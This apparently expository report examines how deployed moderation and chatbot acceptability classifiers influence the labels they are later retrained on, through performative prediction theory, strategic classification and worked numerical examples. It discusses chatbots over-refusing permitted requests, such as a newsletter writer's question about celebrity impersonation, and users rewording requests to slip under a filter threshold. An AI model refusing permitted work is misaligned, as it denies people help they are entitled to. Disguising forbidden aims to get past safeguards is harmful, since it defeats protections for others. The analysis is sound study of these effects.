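# How deploying an acceptability classifier changes the labels it later learns from

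## How a deployed classifier can change its own future labels

An acceptability classifier is a model that sorts requests or posts into allowed and not allowed. Social networks run such models on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A chatbot's classifier may be a separate filter in front of it or the refusal behaviour that developers have trained into it. A separate classifier usually only predicts. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that estimates whether a post is, say, hate speech, and another system that then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human reviewer.

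Developers train and test acceptability classifiers on labels, which are recorded judgments that an item is acceptable or unacceptable. Many labels date from after the classifier went into use, when it may already have changed what people send and how reviewers judge those items. A company that retrains on those labels may therefore be training the classifier partly on its own effects.

### Where labels come from, and why companies keep collecting them

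*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional process, in which a company writes a policy and turns it into detailed guidelines, annotators label content by those guidelines, and engineers train a model on the labels. Moderators also produce labels in their ordinary work. Meta states, on a page about how it orders content for review, that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. Its reviewers once spent most of their time on posts reported by users, many of them harmless. User reports still bring them some posts, but fewer than before, and Meta now prioritizes content that is severe, spreading fast or likely to break the rules.

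Appeals can also supply labels. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, recommends collecting users' appeals and moderators' corrections for later versions. Chatbot companies can use conversation logs. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may train its safety models on consumer conversations flagged for safety review. Some labels don't come from people. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), developers generated about 1.26 million prompts from a written constitution, a document listing what to block and what to let through, so each prompt came with a label. Nearly half were harmless prompts deliberately placed close to a forbidden category. Such a corpus contains no user reactions to an earlier version of the classifier, at least until developers add cases that went wrong in use.

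*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives practical reasons for labeling more than once, based on building OpenAI's moderation model. Models trained on public datasets did badly on live traffic, which looked quite different. The content the team most wanted to catch was also very rare. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, so 10,000 random prompts would include about four involving self-harm and one or two involving hateful threats.

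So the current model helped choose which prompts annotators saw. Some prompts were chosen at random, some because the model scored them as likely violations, and some because their scores were closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. This found up to 22 times as many undesired examples. It is sensible engineering, but the classifier's scores shape the pool of labels before any user has reacted.

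### One request, from refusal to retraining

A chatbot's policy might forbid helping anyone impersonate a real person in order to deceive, but permit open parody and explanations of how such deception works. If the writer of a newsletter about online fraud asks how people set up accounts that imitate celebrities, the policy allows an answer. But a fraudster might type the same sentence, so the classifier may score it just over the threshold, and the chatbot then declines. Refusing a request that the policy allows is called over-refusal.

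She might look elsewhere, and after a few such refusals stop asking the chatbot about fraud. She might press the thumbs-down button, or try again and mention the newsletter, which helps everyone. She might also guess that the word "imitate" caused the refusal, and ask instead for the steps to open an account in a well-known singer's name. That version is shorter, but it omits the only hint that she wanted to describe the practice rather than engage in it.

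Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to its article *How long do you store my data?* It trains on an unflagged conversation only if the user has allowed it or has sent feedback. Whether the classifier flags a conversation therefore partly determines what data the company can learn from.

Later, a reviewer opens the log, which shows the text and, depending on the software, perhaps the score or the word "blocked", but not the newsletter. Without that context, a request for steps to open an account in a singer's name looks bad, so the reviewer marks it unacceptable. Engineers add the record to the training set. The next version gives a higher score to similar questions, very possibly including the original one, and the next parent or bank employee who asks is refused more firmly.

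The cycle can also correct mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's filters against attempts to extract harmful answers. In its preliminary experiments, retraining on harmless topics that an earlier version had over-refused reduced false positives, which are harmless items that the filter blocks. Whether retraining helps depends on what happens between the refusal and the labeling. If the newsletter writer had explained herself and the reviewer had read her explanation, her record would have helped improve the next version.

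### Four changes behind one percentage

Suppose the company draws a random sample of 1,000 requests about celebrity accounts before the classifier goes live, and reviewers mark 200 of them unacceptable. The sample is random to avoid the selection by score that Markov and colleagues used. Some months after launch, the share marked unacceptable has risen from 20% to 25%. At least four things could explain the increase.

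A composition shift is a change in who sends requests, or in what they want. After a refusal, honest askers with a passing interest give up, while people attempting fraud have more reason to persist. The labels are still correct, but they now describe requests from a different mix of people. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, describe the same process in speech recognition. Non-native speakers get poor results and stop using the product, so the developers receive data only from native speakers, and the model may get even worse for non-native speakers. The developers may find this hard to notice because they get no data from the users who left.

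In a wording shift, the same people phrase the same aim differently. For example, the newsletter writer who dropped "imitate" still had the same purpose, but the reviewer has only her new sentence to judge by.

In a reviewer effect, the requests stay the same, but a reviewer labels one differently than they otherwise would because they saw the classifier's verdict. For example, a reviewer who is unsure about a request may label it unacceptable if "blocked" is printed next to it.

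Norm change, which is harder to identify, is a change in what people judge acceptable even when they do not see the classifier's verdict on the item. After chatbots have routinely declined questions about fake accounts for a year, reviewers and everyone else might come to find such questions a little suspicious.

The arithmetic below is invented, but it shows how little the headline figure reveals.

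| Change | How the share reaches 25% | A fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Composition shift | 200 of the 800 harmless askers leave, so 200 of the remaining 800 requests are unacceptable | Refuse harmless askers less often; give more weight to the kinds of request that have thinned out |
| Wording shift | All 1,000 people stay, but 50 harmless requests now read badly | Ask about purpose before refusing; label the first request and the rewording together |
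| Reviewer effect | The 1,000 requests are identical, but reviewers follow the flag on 50 of them | Hide the verdict and collect new labels |
| Norm change | The 1,000 requests are identical and reviewers see no flag, but they object to 50 more | Have the people responsible for the policy decide whether to follow the new standard |

The wrong remedy can be useless or harmful. Relabelling with the verdict hidden from reviewers would remove a reviewer effect. After a composition shift, it would produce the same labels, because those labels were already correct. If the company instead took the 25% as proof that the public had become more dangerous and made the classifier stricter, it would drive away more honest askers and the share would rise again. After a norm change, relabelling without the verdict would give 25% again, which the company could easily mistake for confirmation that the higher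 figure had been correct from the start.

Any of the four changes can also lower the share. Fraudsters may leave or learn to hide their aims. In a live system, several changes probably happen at once and partly cancel out, so a steady percentage is also weak evidence that nothing has changed.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, from concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Composition and wording shifts are roughly covariate shifts, because different requests arrive but a given text would still get the label it got before. Reviewer effects and norm changes are concept shifts, because the same text now gets a different label. Most attempts to tell these four changes apart start from this difference.

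### Drift that would have come anyway, and changes made on purpose

Requests and judgments also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. For example, after a fake account in a singer's name makes the news, fraudsters and worried parents may ask mostly about fake accounts for a month. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls such changes intrinsic drift and distinguishes them from performative drift, which the deployed model causes. The two can occur together, and standard drift detectors, which raise an alarm when the data change, cannot distinguish between them.

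Different causes may still leave different traces. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) includes simulations in which the thing to be predicted changes and accuracy falls while the inputs look the same. For moderation, this suggests that a company that monitors only incoming requests could miss a norm change completely. Identifying a norm change also doesn't establish its cause. People could become warier of questions about celebrity accounts after a year of refusals, which would be an effect of deployment, or after a year of newspaper stories about scams, which would not.

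Deliberate changes to written policy should be easy to account for, because they have a date. If the company forbids all help with celebrity accounts from March onwards, including parody, the share of unacceptable labels should jump in March. The older labels are harder to handle. Palla and colleagues point out that companies revise their guidelines but often find it impractical to relabel existing data, so the training set ends up mixing two standards. They also describe a newer method that puts the policy text into a language model's prompt. A company can then change the rule without a new training set, though it often still checks the model's decisions against human labels.

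Replacing the labeller is also a deliberate change, and can be a large one. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, labelled about 1.25 million comments from news sites and flagged 22.3% of them as toxic. The true- and false-positive rates in the paper imply that only 7 or 8% were toxic according to the dataset's reference labels. Agreement between the two sets of labels was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that switched from the reference labels to Haiku's would see its measured toxicity rate roughly triple on the same comments.

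### No later event settles the label

Predicting loan default is the standard example of a prediction that alters what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that judges an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's data are also incomplete because, as Pagan and colleagues note, a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. But each of those borrowers eventually repays or defaults, whatever the bank believed.

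No comparable event later shows whether the question about celebrity accounts was labeled correctly. Hardly anyone could trace a fake account back to one conversation, and even a perfect trace wouldn't show whether the request was permitted. A fraudster who got his instructions and then lost interest still made a forbidden request, and the newsletter writer's question stays permitted even if one of her readers misuses the article. The label records how a person applied a standard to a text, and Markov and colleagues call the boundaries between their categories "inherently subjective".

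Small changes in a labelling task can shift people's judgments of whether something breaks a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments, and had people label 2,000 items under each rule. For each item, one group of 20 people said only whether certain features were present, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers then applied the rule mechanically. Another 20 read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was usually lower in the group that read the rule. On average, the two groups differed by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. Showing people a classifier's verdict might plausibly shift their judgments too, but experiments would be needed to measure how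 much.

The lack of an outcome to check labels against also makes errors harder to notice. A bank with a bad lending model eventually sees defaults it did not expect. But when a company's reviewers drift towards its classifier's judgments, the two agree more often, which looks like progress on a test set labelled by those same reviewers.

Two bodies of theory deal with this feedback. Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict, and its central concern is where repeated retraining ends up. This feedback can occur without anyone gaming the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who all take the route predicted to be fastest and so jam it. Strategic classification covers the narrower case of people who know something about the rule and spend money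 or effort to change how they appear to it. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which a designer publishes a classifier and a contestant responds to it, while the true classification stays fixed.

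## Retraining on labels the classifier has influenced

A company that retrains its classifier every month on fresh labels will want to know whether the classifier ever stops changing, and whether the final version is any good. Perdomo and colleagues built the performative prediction framework around these questions. Their answers don't depend on why people react to a model, so they apply to reviewers as well as borrowers.

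### Stable models and optimal models

In the framework, θ stands for a model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and z stands for one record, here the text of a request and its label. If the company deploys θ, its new records come from the distribution D(θ), where D is called the distribution map. Both the texts and the labels may depend on θ. The company doesn't know D in advance, so it learns about D(θ) by deploying θ and looking at the records that come in.

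A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts record z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

The difficulty is that θ appears twice, so a new θ changes both the predictions and the records on which the company will judge them. Ordinary training deals only with the predictions, because it looks for the model that best fits the records already collected. If the company then deploys that model, collects new records and trains again, Perdomo and colleagues call the process repeated risk minimization, in which θ₍t+1₎ is the model with the lowest average loss on records from D(θ₍t₎).

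A model is performatively stable if retraining on the records it produced leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model is the best fit to its own records, but a different model might have produced records that were easier to predict.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a company can test for stability by retraining once and seeing whether it gets the same model back. So if routine retraining converges, it converges to a stable model. To confirm that a model is optimal, the company would have to know how well every other model would do on the data its own deployment would produce.

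### Reviewers who lean towards the score

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The coin can stand for a reviewer. Suppose that requests about celebrity accounts come in two wordings. Let x = 1 if the person asks for the steps to set one up, and x = −1 if the person asks how other people do it. The classifier's score is its estimate of the chance that a reviewer will mark the request unacceptable, and it equals 1/2 + θx. The actual chance is

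1/2 + μx + εθx

Here μ describes how reviewers treat the wording when no score influences them, and ε describes how strongly they lean towards the score. With μ = 0.2, uninfluenced reviewers mark 70% of the requests for steps unacceptable and 30% of the others. With ε = 0.2, they move two percentage points for every ten points by which the score departs from 50%. The texts stay the same throughout and only the labels respond, so this is a pure reviewer effect. (The value of ε here is invented. Measured effects come later, with Wikipedia's edit flags.)

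The loss is the squared difference between the score and the label, counting unacceptable as 1 and acceptable as 0. The score that minimizes it is simply the share of requests that reviewers mark unacceptable. After the company deploys θ₍t₎, that share is 1/2 + (μ + εθ₍t₎)x, so retraining gives

θ₍t+1₎ = μ + εθ₍t₎

A classifier with θ = 0 scores everything at 50% and doesn't influence reviewers. Retraining from there gives θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248. It converges when θ = μ + εθ, which means θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The classifier now scores requests for steps at 75%, and reviewers mark 75% of them unacceptable. A calibration check would therefore find no error, even though five of those 75 percentage points exist only because reviewers saw the score.

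To find the optimum, write a = μ + εθ for the reviewers' actual tilt. The average squared loss has two parts. The labels vary, which costs 1/4 − a² however good the score is, and the score may miss the true share, which costs (a − θ)². Adding them and substituting for a gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The loss is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333, where it is about 0.1833, against 0.1875 at the stable point. The optimal classifier scores requests for steps at 83.3%, although reviewers mark only 76.7% of them unacceptable. This exaggeration adds a little error, but it also pushes reviewers further from 50%, which makes their labels easier to predict and reduces the loss by more than the error adds.

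The same formulas show how each version would do if other reviewers, who never saw a score, labelled the same requests.

| Classifier | θ | Score for requests for steps | Share that reviewers then mark unacceptable | Loss on those labels | Loss on labels from reviewers who see no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retrained version | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 | 0.2100 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |
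| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 | 0.2278 |

The two loss columns rank the three classifiers in opposite orders. The classifier with the lowest loss on its own labels influences reviewers most and agrees least with reviewers who judge independently. If the company blocks everything that scores above 80%, for example, the optimal classifier blocks every request for steps, while the stable one blocks none.

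Stronger influence makes the numbers look even better. Perdomo and colleagues keep ε below 1/2 − μ, here 0.3, so that the probabilities stay valid for every θ up to 1. If θ never exceeds 0.5, the example also works with ε = 0.6. Retraining then gives 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and so on, approaching 0.5. At 0.5, the classifier scores requests for steps at 100%, and reviewers mark every one of them unacceptable, though they would have accepted three in ten without the classifier's influence. The loss is zero, and the classifier is both stable and optimal.

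Even μ only records how reviewers label requests without a score. They might already be too harsh on requests for steps, and nothing in the model would reveal it. So neither a stable classifier nor a low loss is evidence that the company has drawn the boundary in the right place.

### Reviewers who lean the other way

A reviewer who has spent weeks undoing over-refusals might start giving flagged requests the benefit of the doubt, which makes ε negative. With ε = −0.5, retraining overshoots and corrects itself, giving 0.2, 0.1, 0.15, 0.125, 0.1375, and eventually 0.133. Someone watching the first few versions might mistake these swings for monthly changes in public opinion, even though the reviewers' habits stayed the same.

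The optimum is now 0.1, with a loss of 0.2300 against 0.2322 at the stable point. The optimal classifier here influences reviewers less than the stable one does. They mark 65% of requests for steps unacceptable under the optimal classifier and 63.3% under the stable one, compared with 70% when they see no score. The loss is lower when labels are more predictable, and contrary reviewers become less predictable the more the classifier influences them. Whether the lowest-loss classifier has a large or small influence therefore depends on whether reviewers tend to follow the score or go against it, which the company can't tell from the loss.

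### When retraining settles

Real classifiers have many parameters, and people react to them in less orderly ways. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining still converges under two assumptions about the loss and one about how people react.

The loss must be strongly convex with a constant γ, which means that as a function of θ it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ. It must also be jointly smooth with a constant β, which means that when either the model or the record changes, the gradient of the loss changes by at most β times as much.

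The assumption about people is ε-sensitivity. For any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Similar models must produce similar data, and ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes.

Under these assumptions, if the company starts from two different models and retrains each once, the distance between the results is at most εβ/γ times the distance between the originals. The reasoning goes in steps. If two models differ by some amount, their data differ by at most ε times that amount. The gradients of the average loss then differ by at most a further factor of β. Because the bowl is steep, a change in the gradient can shift its lowest point by at most that change divided by γ. If εβ/γ is below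 1, or in other words ε < γ/β, the gap shrinks with every round and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. It comes within a distance δ of that model after at most

(1 − εβ/γ)⁻¹ · log(initial distance / δ)

rounds.

In the reviewer example, β and γ both equal 2 and the sensitivity is the absolute value of ε, so the condition holds when ε is between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.2, each round cuts the remaining distance to a fifth. Seven rounds are enough by the formula to get from 0 to within 0.001 of the stable point, but only four are needed.

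A second theorem limits how far a stable model can be from an optimal one. If changing a record by one unit changes the loss by at most L_z, the distance is at most 2L_zε/γ. For the reviewers with ε = 0.2, and with θ kept at or below 0.5, the limit is 0.2 and the actual gap is 0.083. Perdomo and colleagues present this as good news, since plain retraining ends up near the lowest achievable loss. That may well be good news for a lender, whose borrowers eventually repay or default. It is less reassuring for a moderation team, since the optimal model's loss may be low because of the pressure the model puts on reviewers.

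The bound is also of little use when people react strongly. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) warn in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* that a stable model may then be a poor substitute for an optimal one, so they look for the optimum directly. They assume that more accurate classifiers make the data harder to classify and that the true labels don't change, but they don't limit how strongly people react. These assumptions suit loan applicants who make their finances look better than they are. Both assumptions fail when reviewers lean towards a classifier's score, because the reviewers' labels change and become easier to predict.

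### When it doesn't

Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one of the assumptions can stop retraining from converging. In the reviewer example, this happens when reviewers react too strongly. If they contradict the classifier at full strength (ε = −1), retraining alternates endlessly between θ = 0.2 and θ = 0, and never reaches the stable model at θ = 0.1.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge even when people hardly react. The paper's counterexample has a loss of βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and an outcome y that always equals εθ. The only stable model is 0. But the loss is linear in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range unless y is 0. If θ is slightly positive, so is y, and the best fit is −1. Then y becomes negative and the best fit is 1. Retraining jumps between the two ends for every positive ε, however small. It can also fail to converge if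 the loss is strongly convex but not smooth.

For moderation, the most worrying assumption is that similar models produce similar data. A classifier's score may change smoothly, but a chatbot usually either answers or refuses. Suppose that θ is the predicted share of celebrity-account questions that are unacceptable, and that the chatbot refuses all such questions once θ reaches one half. Suppose also, as a deliberate simplification, that only fraudsters ask these questions when the chatbot answers them, and only other people ask when it refuses. Reviewers would then mark every question unacceptable while θ is below one half, and none of them once it is at or above one half. This is the paper's example of a distribution map with no stable model. Retraining on the latest labels gives θ the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the chatbot alternates between refusing everybody and answering everybody.

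Retraining can settle even when the conditions aren't met. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset to simulate applicants who could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but not when they reacted strongly. Updating the model by one small gradient step per deployment also settled when reactions were weak, although none of those runs met the condition of the corresponding theorem.

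The applicants in these simulations followed a formula that the researchers had chosen. To record a real distribution map, someone would have to deploy many different models and watch what people did after each one, and Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so. A moderation team can therefore learn from the theorems which quantities matter, but it cannot yet look up the value of ε for its reviewers or users.

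### Online algorithms and mixtures of models

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) remove the requirement that people react weakly or smoothly by letting the company choose at random among several models instead of committing to one.

Suppose a company keeps past versions of its classifier and picks one at random for each request. This mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. It is stable to within some tolerance if no single model would have lowered the average loss by more than that tolerance.

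The proof uses regret, a standard measure for online algorithms, which update a model as each new record arrives. After T rounds, regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model on the same records. An algorithm has sublinear regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round falls towards zero. Many common algorithms achieve this even when an opponent picks each record after seeing the current model, which is at least as hard as dealing with people who react to a deployed classifier.

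Farina and Perdomo prove that if a company runs any such algorithm and then mixes its T versions of the model in equal parts, the mixture is stable to within the average regret per round. The regret guarantee covers the records that arrived, while stability concerns the average over all records that might have arrived. But the algorithm fixes each model before the next record arrives, so each record is a random draw from the data that the model produces. The chance differences between the records that arrived and that average are therefore zero on average, which leaves only the regret. The proof uses no assumptions about the shape of D.

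Retraining on the whole history of records, instead of only the latest batch, is one of these algorithms when the loss is strongly convex. It makes the chatbot that alternated between refusing and answering everybody converge. Starting from θ = 0, the pooled labels give 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, and so on, approaching one half, which in this case is also the optimum. For the reviewers who lean towards the score, pooling leads to the same 0.25 as before, but more slowly, because the older labels delay the reviewers' influence without removing it.

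Randomizing can be necessary because a single stable model may not exist, as the threshold example shows, and finding one that does exist can be impractical. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, the search belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Randomizing can make results inconsistent for users. The newsletter writer might get an answer in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon, depending on which version she drew.

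### Reaching stability with few deployments

Those guarantees can require deploying many versions of the classifier, one per round. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many rounds for some losses and about twice as many for squared loss. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

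Their method extracts more information from each deployment. It starts with a region of parameter space containing all the candidate models, deploys one of them, and collects a large batch of records. It uses these to estimate the direction in which the loss rises, then discards the part of the region on that side. It repeats these steps until very little of the region is left. A final calculation, which needs no further deployments, determines how often to use each of the models already tried.

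For a model with d parameters and a tolerance of τ, the method needs roughly d·log(1/τ) deployments, so halving the tolerance adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when the tolerance is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the company doesn't have to randomize, because averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

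The number of deployments still grows in proportion to d. That could be practical for a company that adjusts a few dozen weights on top of a fixed language model, but not for one that retrains billions of parameters. The loss must also be convex, which is generally not true of deep neural networks. This requirement can't simply be dropped, because the paper gives a non-convex loss for which every possible mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4.

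None of this means that a stable model is correct. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier proofs that a stable solution can have the highest possible performative risk, and they leave open when stable and optimal models coincide.

### A distribution map that moves

The results so far also all assume that D(θ) depends only on θ. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution of data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the setup as having no memory, because people react to each model as if it were the first one they had encountered. The setup also assumes that people have finished reacting before the company collects its data. Their reaction might take hours for drivers choosing a route and years for loan applicants who have to work out what the bank rewards.

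If seeing the classifier's score sways a reviewer, hiding the score may remove its influence from later labels. Norm change is different, because people can keep a standard after the classifier that shaped it is gone. Reviewers who have seen three years of refusals may judge a new request more harshly than they would have in the first month, even if the classifier hasn't changed. New reviewers may learn the job from old decisions. Experiments discussed later, in connection with rare violations, suggest that standards can also depend on what people have recently seen.

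The reviewer example can be extended, again with invented numbers. Let μ and ε both be 0.2 at the start, and suppose that μ moves a tenth of the way towards the classifier's θ each year. The company retrains often enough to reach each year's stable point, which is 1.25 times that year's μ, so μ grows by 2.5% a year. After ten years μ is about 0.256, and reviewers who see no score mark 75.6% of requests for steps unacceptable, up from 70%. The classifier's score for those requests has risen from 75% to 82%. If the company brought back its original classifier, reviewers would mark about 80.6% of the requests unacceptable, up from 75% when it was first used. The same model now produces different data, so D(θ) is no longer fixed.

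Some versions of the theory allow for memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model by Brown and colleagues in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed classifier and the previous distribution. Stability then requires that the classifier be the best fit to the current data and that the data have stopped changing under that classifier. In one simple case, each round's data are a blend of the previous round's data and a fixed D(θ), so people adjust gradually towards an unchanging distribution. Norms might behave like that, or they might equally keep changing as long as the classifier does, as in the ten-year example, where the labels stop changing only once reviewers mark every request for steps unacceptable.

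The method that needs few deployments relies on a fixed map, and its paper leaves data that depend on history to future work. In their work on online algorithms, Farina and Perdomo let the data depend in any way on every model deployed so far, and they still prove a form of stability: over the whole period, the sequence of models had an average loss about as low as the best single model would have had on the same records. This result is retrospective, so it doesn't imply that the data will settle or that a mixture of the old versions would do well next year.

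The company in the ten-year example easily passes this test. Each year's classifier was the best possible fit to that year's labels, so no single model could have fit the ten years of labels better than the sequence did. Over those ten years, the reviewers' independent standard moved by more than five percentage points, but neither the loss nor the regret would have shown this change.

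## Users who adjust their wording to a known threshold

Strategic classification assumes that people react to a classifier because they want it to accept them, whereas performative prediction doesn't assume a particular reason. A designer who makes this assumption can predict how people will respond to a rule before deploying it. Here users change their texts without changing the correct labels, whereas in the reviewer example the labels changed for the same texts.

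### The designer goes first

*Strategic Classification* calls its players Jury, who designs the classifier, and Contestant, who stands for everyone it judges. Jury publishes a rule f, which returns 1 for accepted inputs and −1 for refused ones. Contestant then replaces each input x with an input y, choosing the y that maximizes

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than refusal, so Contestant makes the cheapest change that turns a refusal into an acceptance if it costs less than 2, and otherwise leaves x alone. Jury's payoff is the share of cases in which the verdict on y matches the correct classification of the original x. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a move and a follower responds, so a sensible leader works out the response beforehand.

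In the paper's opening example, a school notices that the number of books in a child's home predicts success well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy more books, and the number soon predicts very little.

Suppose a chatbot's classifier scores each request for apparent harm from 0 to 1. The policy permits requests that score 0.6 or less as first worded, so the company sets the threshold at 0.6. An answer is worth 1 to the user, and rewording takes effort, which on the same scale is 5 per unit of score. (All these numbers are invented.) Someone whose request first scored 0.7 needs 0.5 of effort to bring it down to 0.6, which is worth it. At 0.8 the effort equals the benefit, so users whose requests first scored up to 0.8 get through.

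A designer who anticipates this rewording tightens the threshold to 0.4. Users can still lower their scores by up to 0.2, so requests that first scored up to 0.6 get through and the classifier again enforces the policy. But this works only if everyone rewords. Users whose requests first score between 0.4 and 0.6 now have to reword them to get answers the policy always allowed, and the chatbot refuses those who don't.

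*Strategic Classification* gives an efficient way to find the best rule from labeled examples when the cost of changing input x to y has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, which the paper calls separable. In the simplest version, each input has a single value, and moving to an input with a higher value costs the difference. The best rule then accepts every input above a certain value. It ignores features that people can change at no cost, because they give Jury, the player who sets the rule, no protection. A spammer can swap one greeting for another at no cost, but can't remove the link to malware without defeating the message's purpose. By the same logic, a chatbot company should ignore the word "imitate", which anyone can replace, and look for whatever a fraudster can't leave out without making the answer useless.

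The paper tests the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard each change would be for a spammer, called a cost function. The method beat a standard classifier even when the simulated spammers gamed the rule only a little and the cost function was partly wrong. But the paper proves that for general cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It isn't obvious that rewording a sentence has a cost function simple enough to avoid this problem.

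### Gaming and improvement

A loan applicant can open extra credit cards because the bank's formula rewards them, or pay off debts and become more likely to repay. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) distinguish gaming from self-improvement and work out when a rule can encourage self-improvement. They show in a shorter version, *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, that if any "reasonable" rule can do this, a simple linear one can too. In this report's terms, improvement changes an input's correct label, while gaming changes only how the input looks.

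The distinction between gaming and improvement fits chatbot requests a little awkwardly. Someone who planned to impersonate a singer but settles for an open parody has improved, since the policy permits parody. A fraudster who adds "for my newsletter" has only disguised his request, so its correct label stays the same. A real newsletter writer who adds the same words doesn't change her correct label either, because her question was already permitted. Her rewording is a clarification, a rephrased request that gives true information about a permitted aim. If gaming means any change of appearance that leaves the correct label the same, it includes both the fraudster's misleading disguise and the newsletter writer's clarification.

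The effect of rewording also depends on what the policy covers. If a news site's rule concerns the text of a comment, someone who deletes an insult has made the comment acceptable, whatever he still thinks of the other person. But when a chatbot's rule concerns what someone wants instructions for, deleting a word can hide that purpose without changing it.

### What honest users pay

Tightening the threshold to 0.4 looks like a complete success if the company measures only accuracy. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, add a measure of what it costs everyone else. The social burden of a classifier is the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it:

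B(f) = E[cheapest accepted change from x | the correct label of x is "accept"]

This measure counts the effort required of a person, whether or not they make that effort. Milli and colleagues chose it partly because they doubt that people respond as perfectly as the theory assumes.

Suppose that the scores of users' first wordings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that lowering a score takes some users 10 units of effort per unit of score instead of 5. These users might be writing in a second language, or might not know what the classifier reacts to. They can lower their scores by only 0.1.

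| Threshold | Highest first score that gets through, at cost 5 | At cost 10 | With no rewording | Social burden at cost 5 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

At a threshold of 0.4, an honest user whose rewording effort is 10 per unit of score gets a refusal if her request first scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Someone with an identical request and an effort of 5 per unit gets an answer. No single threshold suits both groups, because a threshold of 0.5 would be exactly right for the first and too lenient for the second.

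Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As long as looking more acceptable always takes more effort, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary threshold when users game it also puts a higher burden on people who deserve acceptance. If one group's effort is a fixed multiple of another's for the same change, the gap between their burdens also grows, here from 0.04 to 0.17 as the threshold tightens from 0.5 to 0.4.

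Groups can also have different scores before anyone adjusts to the threshold. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When Milli and colleagues assumed a hypothetical cost for each extra point, a stricter cutoff always widened the gap in burden between the two groups. They also describe job applicants whose grammatical mistakes are taken for carelessness when the actual reason is that English is their second language. A classifier that has learned to associate clumsy phrasing with fraud would misjudge honest requests in the same way. Milli and colleagues conclude that institutions should often choose a threshold between the ordinary one and the one that best resists gaming.

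### People who would rather go further

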